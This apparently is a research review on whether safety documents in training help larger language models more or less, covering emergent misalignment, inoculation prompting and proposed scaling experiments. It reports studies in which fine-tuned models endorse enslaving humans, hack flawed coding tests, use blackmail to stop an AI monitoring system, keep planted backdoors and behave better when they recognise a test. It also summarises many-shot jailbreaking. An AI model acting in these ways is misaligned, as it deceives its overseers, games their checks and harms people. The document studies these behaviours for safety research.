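Experiments on emergent misalignment test how far models generalize from their training data. In the original experiment, reported in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and some of the models then endorsed enslaving humans. If more capable models are more prone to this, they may also generalize more broadly from good data.

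The best evidence that harmful fine-tuning data misaligns larger models more comes from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, and separately on secure code to subtract the general effect of fine-tuning. Another language model then scored how aligned their completions of 240 neutral sentence openings were, from 0 to 10. The gap in scores between the secure and insecure versions had a correlation of 0.67 with model size. It was about 3.7 points for DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, and close to zero for the smallest ones. When they fine-tuned on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models they tested became misaligned, and the correlation with size was 0.90.

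Schreiber and Goldstein suggest a threshold for insecure code at about 200 billion parameters, because only models above that size showed a significant effect in every run. The threshold looks less clear-cut in their numbers, since a 70-billion-parameter Llama model averaged a gap of 1.5 points over two runs, more than the 1.1 points for a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, though only one of the Llama runs was significant.

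Learning rates could also explain part of the correlation, since Schreiber and Goldstein set them separately for each model. When they cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, about three-quarters of the misalignment disappeared and the model still learned the task almost as well. If the rates were slightly too high for the largest models, the resulting misalignment could look like an effect of size. The medical result has a different problem because its test includes questions about harm and human safety, so a larger model might score worse partly because it learned the training task better.

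Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship between a model's size and how much fine-tuning increased its misbehaviour. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy, on questions outside each dataset's subject. If *r*₀ and *r*₁ are the rates of misbehaviour before and after fine-tuning, their score is (*r*₁ − *r*₀)/(1 − *r*₀). A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model always misbehaves after fine-tuning.

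| Model | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 0.22 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0.22 |
| Ministral 3 | 14 billion | 0.57 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 billion | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 0.31 |

Size made little difference within the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families. The two newest models, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, changed the least. This could mean that better training makes models more resistant, but Qwen3.8 may have changed little because of how it was fine-tuned. The researchers trained small added components, which did not alter the part that passes information between tokens in 48 of the model's 64 layers. Ministral lost almost 7 percentage points of general ability, so incompetence may explain part of its high score. The researchers fine-tuned each model only once on each dataset.

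These results make it doubtful that susceptibility rises steadily with size. Below 70 billion parameters, the model family and its training seem to matter more. Domingues and colleagues tested nothing larger than 70 billion, so there could still be a threshold above 200 billion.

Some evidence suggests that fitting bad data more closely makes a model misbehave more outside that data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that misalignment usually rose roughly logarithmically as the loss on the narrow training data fell. If larger models reach a lower loss on the same examples, they would be expected to become more misaligned. The matching argument also depends on a link between fitting data closely and behaving differently elsewhere, although here the behaviour is bad.

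How far the effect spreads also depends on how closely the test resembles the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured each test prompt's distance from the training prompts in a model's internal activity before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The same content also caused about half as much misalignment when the researchers presented it as code instead of as requests for advice. If the effects of safety documents spread in a similar way, we would expect the documents to help most on tests that resemble them. This would fit OpenAI's results, where the documents helped on two-option questions but not on tasks with tools.

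Good initial alignment may not protect a model from bad fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned lost more alignment, even after accounting for size. These models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning, and a model that starts with a high score can drop further. But Tice and colleagues also found that training on aligned documents gave no consistent protection against emergent misalignment.

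### Safety examples in order of difficulty

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, changed the order of safety examples and found a benefit that grew sharply with model size. They started with models from which other developers had removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests, then trained them on pairs of safe and unsafe answers using direct preference optimization.

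The staged method trains a model on pairs of safe and unsafe answers in three stages of increasing difficulty, gradually adding harder pairs within each stage. A pair counts as easy if the untrained model's own answer is closer to the safe answer than to the unsafe one. Preference optimization penalizes a model for moving too far from a reference copy, and the staged method updates that copy between stages. Compared with training in random order, it reduced harmful responses to unfamiliar prompts by 1.6 percentage points in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 13 points at 4 billion and 29 points at 8 billion.

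The gap between the staged method and ordinary training with random ordering grew in larger models because ordinary training did worse. Its rate of harmful responses rose to about 33% in the largest model, while the staged method's rate stayed between 2% and 8% and did not improve with model size.

Size may not be the reason. The 8-billion-parameter model came from a different uncensored release than the two smaller ones, and each result comes from a single run. In the main experiments, which used three runs per method, the gain was 25 points for this Qwen3 model but about 8 points for two other models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. That difference between models of similar size is as large as the increase in gain between the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models in the scaling experiment. When Kumar and colleagues used the original releases, with their safety training intact, the staged method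 never gained more than 3 points, because there were few harmful responses left to prevent.

These experiments varied post-training, so they provide little evidence about the best order for safety documents in pretraining. They show that the same safety examples can leave a larger model less safe than a smaller one if the training method is poorly suited to the larger model. A developer who saw only the 29-point gain might wrongly conclude that larger models absorb safety data better.

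### Stronger uptake helps later training too

If larger models learn more from each document, they probably also learn more from whatever comes later. Suppose safety documents lower the log-odds of misbehaviour by 2 and later bad data raises them by 1.5, for a net improvement of 0.5. In a model that responds twice as strongly to both, the shifts are 4 and 3, and the improvement doubles to 1. If the bad data instead raised the log-odds by 2.5 in the first model, the net harm would be 0.5 in that model and 1 in the more responsive one. The same amount of bad data would cancel the safety documents in both models, so learning more from each document would not by itself protect a larger model from something like the 2% of contrary examples that overturned the trading charter.

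Larger models may also need fewer examples in good post-training. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) measured how much fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters needed to reach a fixed safety target. For risky dispositions, which the models expressed in two-choice questions, the compute needed grew as *N*^0.48, where *N* is the number of parameters. Each example takes compute roughly in proportion to *N*, so a model ten times larger needed about a third as many examples. For false answers, the compute needed hardly changed with size, which implies that a model ten times larger needed about a tenth as many examples.

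The trend for false answers was much weaker when the target was relative to each model's initial error rate, so part of the result reflects where the models started. In both cases, the compute needed also grew faster towards the largest sizes, approaching the rate at which larger models need as many examples as smaller ones. The trend for sycophancy was too uncertain to classify. Still, if a large model needs fewer examples to correct its dispositions, developers may have less need for safety documents, and someone who wants to remove the documents' effect may also need fewer examples.

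Later training may not remove behaviour it doesn't target. Canale also planted a backdoor in the models. Fine-tuning removed it within 128 to 256 examples when the trainer knew the trigger, but safety training that didn't rely on knowing it failed at four of the five sizes. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which backdoors planted after pretraining were more likely to survive in larger models. Safety documents might likewise keep their influence in situations that post-training doesn't cover, but so might any harmful behaviour learned for those situations.

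## Experiments that set the prompt against the training data

Later training overrides earlier training by changing a model's parameters. A prompt can also shift a model's behavior away from what it learned, without changing the parameters. The generalization view predicts that more capable models will more readily follow a prompt that contradicts their training, because they learn more from whatever is in the prompt. This is the view's most testable claim, because researchers can write prompts that contradict the training data and check whether models of each size follow the prompt or the data.

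### Two old results

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023). Wei and colleagues gave models 16 examples per category of a simple task, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, but flipped every label. A model that ignores the examples still labels new reviews correctly, while one that learns from them gets most wrong.

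With correct labels in the prompt, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 averaged 90% accuracy. With flipped labels, its accuracy against the correct labels fell to 22.5%, so it had mostly adopted the reversed meanings. Small models' accuracy barely changed, and even the largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion parameters, fell only to the level of random guessing. The trend was similar in Google's PaLM models, which make a cleaner comparison because they differ only in size, from 8 to 540 billion parameters.

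The larger models followed the flipped examples even though they had presumably learned the meaning of "positive" more thoroughly, which should have made the examples harder to follow. In these models, the influence of the examples seems to have grown faster with size than the resistance to them, as the generalization view requires.

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) studied long prompts full of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. According to Anthropic's summary, the prompts' effectiveness followed a power law in the number of exchanges, as ordinary in-context learning does, and larger models often needed fewer exchanges. Fine-tuning a model to refuse such prompts only raised the number needed, which fits what Arora and colleagues found about post-training in their Llama model.

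Both results come from old models. Wei and colleagues tested models from 2022 or earlier, and the curves in Anthropic's summary are for Claude 2.0, from 2023. Wei and colleagues also found an exception. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM fine-tuned to follow instructions, never did better than guessing when the labels were flipped, even at 540 billion parameters. This exception matters more now because almost every assistant in use today has had much more post-training than Flan-PaLM.

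### Labels and facts in newer models

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the flipped-label test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that models of this size cannot override the meanings of labels. The reported "override rate" was exactly zero, but that rate counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which no answer can do. Accuracy is more informative. With eight flipped examples, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on film reviews fell from over 90% to 47–48%. It followed the prompt about half the time, roughly as often as the largest GPT-3 model did in the tests by Wei and colleagues. The number of parameters at which models start to follow flipped labels is probably not fixed.

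A prompt can also override a small model's training if the pattern in the prompt is simple. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight examples that all had the same label, such as "cat". The models then labelled descriptions of dogs correctly at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples had balanced labels. Repeating a label is easier than working out that two labels have been swapped. So a small model might readily copy misbehaviour that it sees many times in a prompt, and larger models might have an advantage only when the pattern takes some inference.

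For facts, the trend with size is the opposite. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gave 31 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, statements like "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. Larger models gave the memorized answer more often (rank correlation 0.53).

Part of this trend is a floor effect, since a model can't answer from a fact it never learned. The correlation was about 0.8 for book authors and company founders, which many of the smaller models had not learned. It was only 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages, which most models above a billion parameters had learned. Even on those facts, the larger models were no more likely to follow the prompt over their training data.

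These findings conflict less than they seem to. A single false sentence is weak evidence against a fact that appeared thousands of times in a model's training data, and a good reasoner should discount it. Thirty-two consistent examples are strong evidence that somebody has redefined the labels. Larger models could be better at weighing both kinds of evidence. If so, safety training should hold up better in larger models against a bare assertion in the prompt, but worse against a long, consistent set of examples.

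The wording of the prompt can matter more than either. In one 14-billion-parameter model, Fouilhé and colleagues changed the rate of memorized answers by as much as 95 percentage points by rephrasing the question. Replacing the one false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models follow the prompt more. A trend measured with one prompt template could easily disappear with another.

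### Following the prompt as a trained habit

A model may follow a prompt over its training data because it was trained to do so, not because the prompt provided stronger evidence. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) gives an early demonstration. Instruction tuning had made models worse at following flipped labels. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels, so the models had to learn each label's meaning from the examples. This restored the ability to follow flipped labels at every model size, although the new training included no flipped labels.

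Fouilhé and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training can raise or lower the share of memorized answers. In the Qwen3 family, it lowered the share by 13 percentage points on average. In the Ministral 3 family, it raised the share by 21 points in the instruction-tuned version and lowered it by 5 points in the reasoning-tuned version.

The clearest evidence from commercial models is in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026). Jeripity Venkata asked models questions about films, books and similar subjects, each preceded by a sentence giving a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated the wrong answer 98% to 99% of the time. When Claude and GPT-5.5 had given their own answer in an earlier turn, they switched to the wrong one about 85% of the time, and less often for well-known facts.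 When instructed to rely on their own knowledge, the three models repeated the wrong answer only 6% to 12% of the time. Given the same instruction, two open models, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3, still repeated it 51% and 71% of the time.

The 98% and the models' ability to ignore the false sentence on request both mostly show how well developers had trained these models to do what the prompt asks. The models were obeying the prompt even when they ignored the false sentence, so neither result measures how strongly the training data influenced them. The 98% also doesn't prove that prompts overpower training in capable models, because the same models knew many of the right answers and could use them when asked.

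It is hard to test the generalization view by comparing finished assistants, because more capable assistants have usually had more training in following instructions and so may defer more to the prompt even if capability itself has no effect. Deference is also not always a failure of a safety intervention, since an assistant should accept a user's odd labels but not copy harmful conduct from its prompt. Training documents could in principle teach a model to tell these cases apart, but none of these experiments on facts and labels tried that.

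### The same lesson as a prompt and as documents

Experiments on reward hacking bear more directly on the question of character. They use inoculation prompting, a way to train on flawed data while limiting how far the flaws spread. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour or calls it acceptable, then leave it out when they use the model. Two 2025 papers, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*, introduced the technique (Tan, Woodruff et al.; Wichers, Ebtekar et al.).

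Wichers and colleagues offer a simple explanation of why it works. Training raises a bad trait until it reaches the level that the training data rewards, and some of the increase carries over to other prompts. A smaller increase therefore leaves less to carry over. Suppose the data rewards cheating 90% of the time. A model that cheats 10% of the time would have to move by 80 points, but if an instruction already makes it cheat 80% of the time, training adds only 10. As this explanation predicts, instructions that produced more of the bad behaviour before training gave better protection afterwards.

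The instruction may not produce the behaviour. In several experiments in *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the prompts often failed to elicit harmful advice, possibly because the models refused. Telling the model to play a villainous adviser worked better. If refusals are the reason, a model with stronger safety training might be harder to inoculate this way.

Another difficulty is that the model still learns the trait. Tan and colleagues found that their inoculated models rarely misbehaved by default, but a system prompt as short as "You are evil" brought the misbehaviour back.

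Jose and Stastny compared an inoculation prompt with training documents that carried much the same message. The prompt kept a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from becoming broadly misaligned when it learned to hack. Training on the documents convinced the model that hacking was acceptable but did not prevent the misalignment. This training used about 200 million tokens of the documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary documents. The reinforcement learning used 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, and every model's prompt explained how to cheat on them. One version of the inoculation prompt added that hacking was helpful here because it would reveal weaknesses in the training environment.

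The documents did some harm before any reinforcement learning. In one test, a model could use blackmail to stop the launch of a system for monitoring AI. The original model almost never took a misaligned action, while the model trained on the documents took one about 90% of the time. Jose and Stastny aren't sure why, and this test is less realistic than their others. The table doesn't include it.

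| Misalignment score, without the monitoring test | Before learning to hack | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents, no inoculation prompt | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

Learning to hack raised misalignment about four times as much in the model trained on documents that described hacking as acceptable. Mixing more ordinary text in with these documents did not remove their initial harm.

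The model's statements about hacking poorly predicted how learning to hack would affect it. On average, the documents made the model more approving of hacking than one of the two inoculation prompts did, yet they gave no protection. A developer who relied on questioning the model would have wrongly concluded that the documents had worked. When the researchers used documents and prompts together, the prompts still helped, but the one that had produced less approval than the documents became unreliable.

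Context may be stronger than training data, but the two methods also differ in when they apply. An inoculation prompt is present during training and absent afterwards, so the model can learn that it hacks when told to. The documents' message can't be removed in the same way, so whatever the model learns about itself from hacking can apply everywhere. Jose and Stastny's explanation is that the documents had to override an existing link between cheating and bad character, and 200 million tokens may have been too few. Their experiment doesn't separate these explanations. They also suggest that documents about the specific hacks, or training all the parameters instead of a small added set, might have worked better.

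### Documents that give a marker its meaning

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* describes a way to switch off the effect of training documents. The documents confine misbehaviour by AI systems to a "quarantine" mode, marked by an invented token. The researchers included the token in the system prompt while training the model on harmful advice and left it out during testing.

The marker did not help on its own. When the system prompt contained it but the model had not been trained on the documents that define it, the model became as misaligned as one with no intervention. With 300 million tokens of documents, the 120-billion-parameter model gave harmful advice in 21% of cases instead of 49%. It still learned harmless features of the same training data, such as answering in German. Training data and context can therefore work together, which an experiment that only sets them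 against each other would not show.

An ordinary inoculation prompt, which needs no documents, did better on harmful advice and about equally well on tests less like the training data. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward models only for dangerous advice, the broadest set of documents kept misalignment low outside the special mode in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. Inoculation prompting did better when the reward also covered formatting instructions. In that case, adding such instructions to the test questions brought back much of the misalignment in the midtrained models, apparently because they had come to associate the bad behaviour with the format as well as the marker.

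The researchers could also bring the behaviour back in the midtrained 120-billion-parameter model by telling it in ordinary words, without the invented token, that it was in a certain mode.

| Mode named in the system prompt | Harmful advice | Misalignment on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
| Sandbox | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation | 43% | 33% |
| Quarantine | 51% | 37% |

Without the documents, the two rates were 49% and 41%, so the word "quarantine" cancelled nearly all of the documents' benefit. None of these words had any effect before the training on harmful advice, so the model must have extended what it learned under the marker to words with related meanings. In the reinforcement learning experiments, system prompts that said the model was not in the special mode often triggered the misbehaviour anyway.

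Greater capability might strengthen the boundary if the model understood the denial, but weaken it if the model were quicker to see that a sandbox resembles a quarantine. Jose and Stastny used only one model size, and the neologism researchers tried these words only at 120 billion parameters, so neither experiment shows which effect would be larger.

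## Experiments that would tell the two views apart

Studies of safety documents have so far compared two to four model sizes, and usually the training tokens, model family or dose also changed between sizes. Six experiments would give more direct evidence. In the table of predictions, "effect" means the drop in the log-odds of misalignment compared with an otherwise identical model trained without the documents.

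| Experiment | The matching view predicts | The generalization view predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Vary parameters, tokens and dose separately | At a fixed share of documents, the effect grows with parameters and with tokens | At a fixed share, the effect shrinks as either grows |
| Add contrary examples at each size | Larger models need at least as many to cancel the effect | Larger models need fewer, especially in the prompt |
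| Use tests near to and far from the documents | The effect grows on near tests, and no faster on far ones | The effect shrinks on far tests, whatever happens on near ones |
| Give the same model more time to reason | The effect stays about the same | The effect shrinks as reasoning gets longer |
| Present the same content as fiction, plainly synthetic text or credible reports | Every version works better in larger models | Fiction and synthetic text lose ground to credible reports in larger models |
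| Vary the amount and kind of reinforcement learning | Larger models keep at least as much of the effect | The effect fades with more training, and faster in larger models |

These are fairly pure versions of the two views. Someone could expect larger models to learn more from documents and still think reinforcement learning will wear the effect away.

### Parameters, tokens and dose

Suppose researchers train models with 0.69, 2.2 and 6.9 billion parameters, and five versions at each size:

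| Training tokens | Tokens of safety documents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 55 billion | None | 0% |
| 55 billion | 0.55 billion | 1% |
| 550 billion | None | 0% |
| 550 billion | 0.55 billion | 0.1% |
| 550 billion | 5.5 billion | 1% |

Comparing models of different sizes trained on the same number of tokens isolates the effect of parameters. The researchers can also train models of one size on a corpus ten times larger, holding constant either the number of documents or their share of the corpus. They keep the source of the ordinary text, the style of the documents, the tests and the post-training the same throughout. They should also avoid tuning the recipe at only one size, which would favour that size.

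For the analysis, they can fit

log-odds of misalignment = *a* + *bx* + *cI* + *dxI*,

where *x* is the base-10 logarithm of the model's size relative to the smallest model, and *I* is 1 for models trained with the documents and 0 for the others. The coefficient *c* is the change that the documents cause in the smallest model, so it is negative if they help. The coefficient *d* is how much that change grows or shrinks with each tenfold increase in size. If *c* is −1.0 and *d* is −0.5, for example, the documents lower the log-odds by 1.0 in the smallest model and by 1.5 in one ten times larger.

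When the documents help, a negative *d* supports the matching view and a positive *d* supports the generalization view. The researchers can estimate a similar coefficient for tokens, once with the documents' share of the training data fixed and once with their number fixed. The effect could easily grow in the first case and shrink in the second, which would mean the share matters more than the number.

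The sign of *d* doesn't show why the effect changes, so the researchers should also measure each model's loss on similar held-out documents. If larger models predicted these documents better but responded less to the intervention, that would be strong evidence against the matching view. If they responded more, the generalization view would be wrong in this range, but something other than closer fit might be the reason. The researchers could check by comparing a large and a small model with about the same loss on these documents.

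### How small a trend the sweep could detect

With two model sizes, the estimate of *d* depends on four misalignment rates. If the log-odds of each has a standard error of 0.2, the difference between the two effects has a standard error of √(4 × 0.2²) = 0.4. A 95% confidence interval then extends about 0.8 in each direction, so researchers couldn't distinguish a smaller estimated difference from zero. They would detect a true difference of 0.8 only about half the time, and the true difference would have to be about 1.1 for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

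The trends people care about may be smaller than this. On the AI-risk dilemmas, the effect Minder and colleagues measured grew from about 0.1 to at least 0.7. With these standard errors, growth of 0.6 would not be significant, but the jump from 0.3 to 1.9 between the 4- and 12-billion-parameter dispatcher models would be.

Asking many questions makes the error from the choice of questions small. Baines and colleagues scored 3,000 decisions per model, which gives a standard error of about 0.04 in the log-odds of following the Charter if the decisions are independent. The variation between training runs is a bigger problem, and more questions don't reduce it. Their control versions, which differed only in how much ordinary text they were trained on, give a rough estimate of this variation. After the ambiguous fine-tuning, the log-odds had a standard deviation of 0.26 across the four controls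 with 12 billion parameters and 0.35 across the four with 27 billion. Some of that may be due to the different amounts of text. If most of it is chance, reaching a standard error of 0.2 would take two or three training runs per version.

Pretraining might be less noisy. Tice and colleagues cite work suggesting that training is surprisingly stable across random seeds. Whether this holds for misalignment rates is worth checking before relying on it.

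Widening the range of model sizes improves the precision of *d* more than adding sizes within the range. With two sizes a factor of 10 apart, the standard error of *d* is 0.4 per tenfold increase in size. With two sizes a factor of 100 apart, it is 0.2. A third size halfway between them on a logarithmic scale doesn't make *d* more precise, but it shows whether the trend is straight. The effect might appear at some minimum size and then decline, and a single slope could then be close to zero and hide both changes.

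### What the sweep would cost

Each of the main models that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours on an H100, an Nvidia chip for training AI. Computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so other models should take about

20,000 × (parameters / 6.9 billion) × (tokens / 550 billion) hours.

| Parameters | Hours for the five versions |
|---|---|
| 0.69 billion | 6,400 |
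| 2.2 billion | 20,400 |
| 6.9 billion | 64,000 |
| Total | about 91,000 |

At about $35,000 per 20,000 hours, one complete set costs about $160,000 and three cost about $480,000. These figures leave out post-training and testing. Adding a model with 69 billion parameters would take another 640,000 hours per set, or about $1.1 million. The larger model would be badly undertrained, with 8 tokens per parameter at most. Giving it 80 tokens per parameter, like the best-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, would take 2 million hours for one run.

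Researchers could use much less compute by saving a copy of a long run after 55 billion tokens and finishing it separately with a falling learning rate. If they add the documents only in the last billion tokens, each extra version of the 6.9-billion-parameter model takes about 36 hours, so they could train dozens. Because these versions would all share one pretraining run, the variation between them would understate the real uncertainty. They also couldn't show whether the trend is different when the documents are spread throughout pretraining, which the work on synthetic personas suggests is possible.

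### Contrary examples and contrary prompts

To measure the override dose, researchers would give models of several sizes increasing numbers of examples of misaligned behaviour, from none to perhaps a thousand. In one version of the experiment, they would fine-tune the models on the examples. In the other, they would put the same examples in the prompt, or as many as fit. The safety documents, the instruction tuning and the tests would stay the same. Researchers would also need to give the examples to models trained without the safety documents, because the examples change those models' behaviour too.

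"Cancelled" has two reasonable definitions, which can give different results. One is that the model trained on documents returns to the original rate of the model without them. The other is that the two models behave alike after the same contrary examples. In GLM, 2% contrary examples cancelled the effect of the Charter documents by the first definition but not the second.

A larger model might also need fewer contrary examples just because the documents had less effect on it. It is therefore better to report both the shift from the documents and the shift that a fixed set of contrary examples causes in the control. Their ratio shows which one grows faster. The dispatcher results give a crude version of this ratio. The shift from the Charter documents, divided by the shift from 164 contrary examples in the control, was about 1.6 at 12 billion parameters, 0.7 at 27 billion and 1.1 in GLM.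 These ratios show no clear trend, but they come from single runs with different doses.

If the ratio fell steadily as models got larger, that would count against the matching view, and if it stayed level or rose, that would count against the generalization view. The result could differ between fine-tuning and prompts, so both need testing. The prompts should include bare assertions, which a larger model might be better at ignoring, and long sets of consistent examples, which it might be better at learning from.

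The experiments should also include arguments over several turns. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* used 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single false fact. Researchers could repeat that procedure with models of several sizes, using documents about how an AI system behaves instead, and count how many rounds of argument it takes to change each model's answer.

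### Tests near to and far from the documents

This experiment keeps the same models and documents and varies how closely the test questions resemble the documents. Researchers should measure that resemblance in a single reference model, so that the same questions count as close to the documents or far from them at every model size.

The gap between near and far tests can't separate the two views by itself. Suppose the effect grows from 1.0 in a small model to 2.0 in a large one on near tests, and from 0.5 to 0.8 on far tests. The gap widens from 0.5 to 1.2, as the matching view predicts. Now suppose the effect stays at 1.0 on near tests and falls from 0.5 to 0.1 on far tests. The gap widens again, from 0.5 to 0.9, but this time the generalization view predicts the result. The effect on far tests distinguishes the two cases, because it grows in the first and shrinks in the second.

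A larger effect on far tests as model size increased would count against the generalization view, while a smaller effect on near tests would count against the matching view. If the effect grew faster on far tests than on near ones, as it did between the two synthetic-persona models, that would support the matching view's prediction but not its explanation.

Far tests also tend to be harder, so small models are more likely to show floor effects. Researchers can check for this by asking each model which of the two actions the developers would object to, then comparing sizes only on scenarios that every model understands. Baines and colleagues recommend writing easy test cases in advance for a similar reason. In their first version of the dispatcher task, the Charter didn't always determine a single crew, and models picked the cheapest of those that remained. The task therefore mixed the two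 motives, and the researchers learned this only by testing a model they had already midtrained.

### The same weights with short and long reasoning

Researchers can compare short with long reasoning without new training if they already have two matching reasoning models, one trained with the documents and one without. They would give both models the same prompts, limit their reasoning to 0, 250, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, and measure the documents' effect at each limit.

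Researchers have to fix the length of the reasoning. Otherwise, models usually produce longer reasoning for harder questions, so comparing short and long answers would partly mean comparing easy and hard questions. A useful control would replace the reasoning with the same amount of irrelevant text, to check whether the effect fades just because the prompt is further from the answer.

Researchers could also swap the two models' reasoning. If the model without the documents chooses well after reading the other's reasoning, the documents work mainly by changing what a model considers. If it doesn't, the documents probably influence the final choice in some way that doesn't appear in the written reasoning.

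If the effect declined steadily with length, that would be evidence against the matching view. If it were as large at 16,000 tokens as at zero tokens, that would be evidence against the generalization view, though less decisive than it seems, because developers might train later models to question their own values.

### Fiction, synthetic text and credible reports

To test whether capable models learn less from documents that seem unreliable, researchers could write each document in three versions: a short story, a text with a notice that a language model wrote it for training, and a text that reads like a report in a reputable publication. The events, the AI system's choice, its reasons and the length would stay the same. Researchers would then train models of several sizes on each version and compare the results.

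Slocum and colleagues provide a good template for experiments on false facts. They revised one finished set of documents in several ways. Changing how credible the sources seemed made little difference, but replacing technical language with everyday words lowered belief on some tests, especially one in which the model had to compare the false fact with highly technical text. So the vocabulary has to stay the same across the three versions, or researchers could mistake an effect of wording for an effect of trust.

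If all three versions kept the same effect as models grew, that would be evidence against the idea that capable models discount untrustworthy text. A decline in the effect of the credible reports would be evidence against the matching view. A growing gap between fiction and reports is harder to interpret, because a model that fits its data more closely might also learn that stories and real deployments follow different patterns. Researchers could check whether the model still behaves well when it writes stories. If it does, it has learned from the documents but applies what it learned only to fiction. If it behaves worse there too, it has more likely discounted the documents altogether.

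### Documents and reinforcement learning

OpenAI's and Anthropic's results disagree, which is a reason to vary the kind of reinforcement learning as well as the amount. A single team would start with three copies of a model, one trained on documents about aligned AI, one on documents about misaligned AI, and one on unrelated text of the same length. It would then train each copy with one of three rewards: for correct answers to technical problems, for harmless behaviour, or for passing tasks that a model can pass by cheating. The amount of reinforcement learning would range from none to about as much computation as pretraining used, and the team would repeat everything with a model of a different size.

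If the effect faded faster in the larger model, that would count against the matching view. If it remained intact at both sizes after the largest amount of training, that would count against the generalization view. The effect might also depend on what is rewarded, fading when the reward is for correct answers and surviving when it is for harmlessness, equally at both sizes. That would explain much of the difference between the two companies' results without favouring either view about capability.

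A small version is feasible. In a side experiment, Baines and colleagues trained a 31-billion-parameter model for 64 steps at about 80 minutes each on eight H200 chips, or roughly 680 chip-hours. But this is a tiny amount of reinforcement learning by commercial standards. Using as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining would take another 20,000 H100-hours for each 6.9-billion-parameter model. Combining three sets of documents with three rewards requires nine models, so one model size would take 180,000 H100-hours, about twice as much as the whole pretraining sweep. A second size should probably be larger, because a much smaller model might solve too few of the technical problems to learn anything from the reward.

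### When the model recognizes the test

Larger models may behave differently in all six experiments because they are better at recognizing tests. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. OpenAI notes that this kind of awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

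If models recognize that they are being tested, the results could falsely support either view. Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time when it recognizes a test, whatever it was trained on. When it doesn't recognize the test, it misbehaves 40% of the time without the documents and 20% with them. In a small model that recognizes 10% of tests, the documents would reduce the overall rate of misbehavior from 36.5% to 18.5%, a shift of 0.9 in log-odds. In a large model that recognizes 90%, they would reduce it from 8.5% to 6.5%, a shift of only 0.3. The effect would seem to shrink with size, even though the documents work equally well in both models when the test isn't recognized.

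The documents could also teach a model to recognize tests, since many of them describe the kind of dilemma that tests contain. Suppose this is their only effect, and they raise a large model's recognition rate from 20% to 60% but don't affect a small model, which never recognizes a test. The large model's misalignment rate would fall from 33% to 19%, a shift of 0.7, and the small model's would stay at 40%. This would look like good evidence for the matching view.

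Recognition may not rise smoothly with size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) argues that it does, based on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, but it left out the Qwen family because its results were anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) included Qwen and found no such pattern. It used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether the prompt is a test. A probe scores 0.5 for guessing and 1 for always being right. The best score in the Qwen 2.5 family rose from 0.71 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.79 at 3 billion, then fell to 0.69 at 7 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.76 at 2 billion to 0.59 at 27 billion. Researchers should therefore measure recognition in every model they compare, with and without the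 documents.

A model can also recognize a test without changing its behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in safety tests and in similar real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's objective did. Naming a wrong objective shifted the results substantially in the opposite direction.

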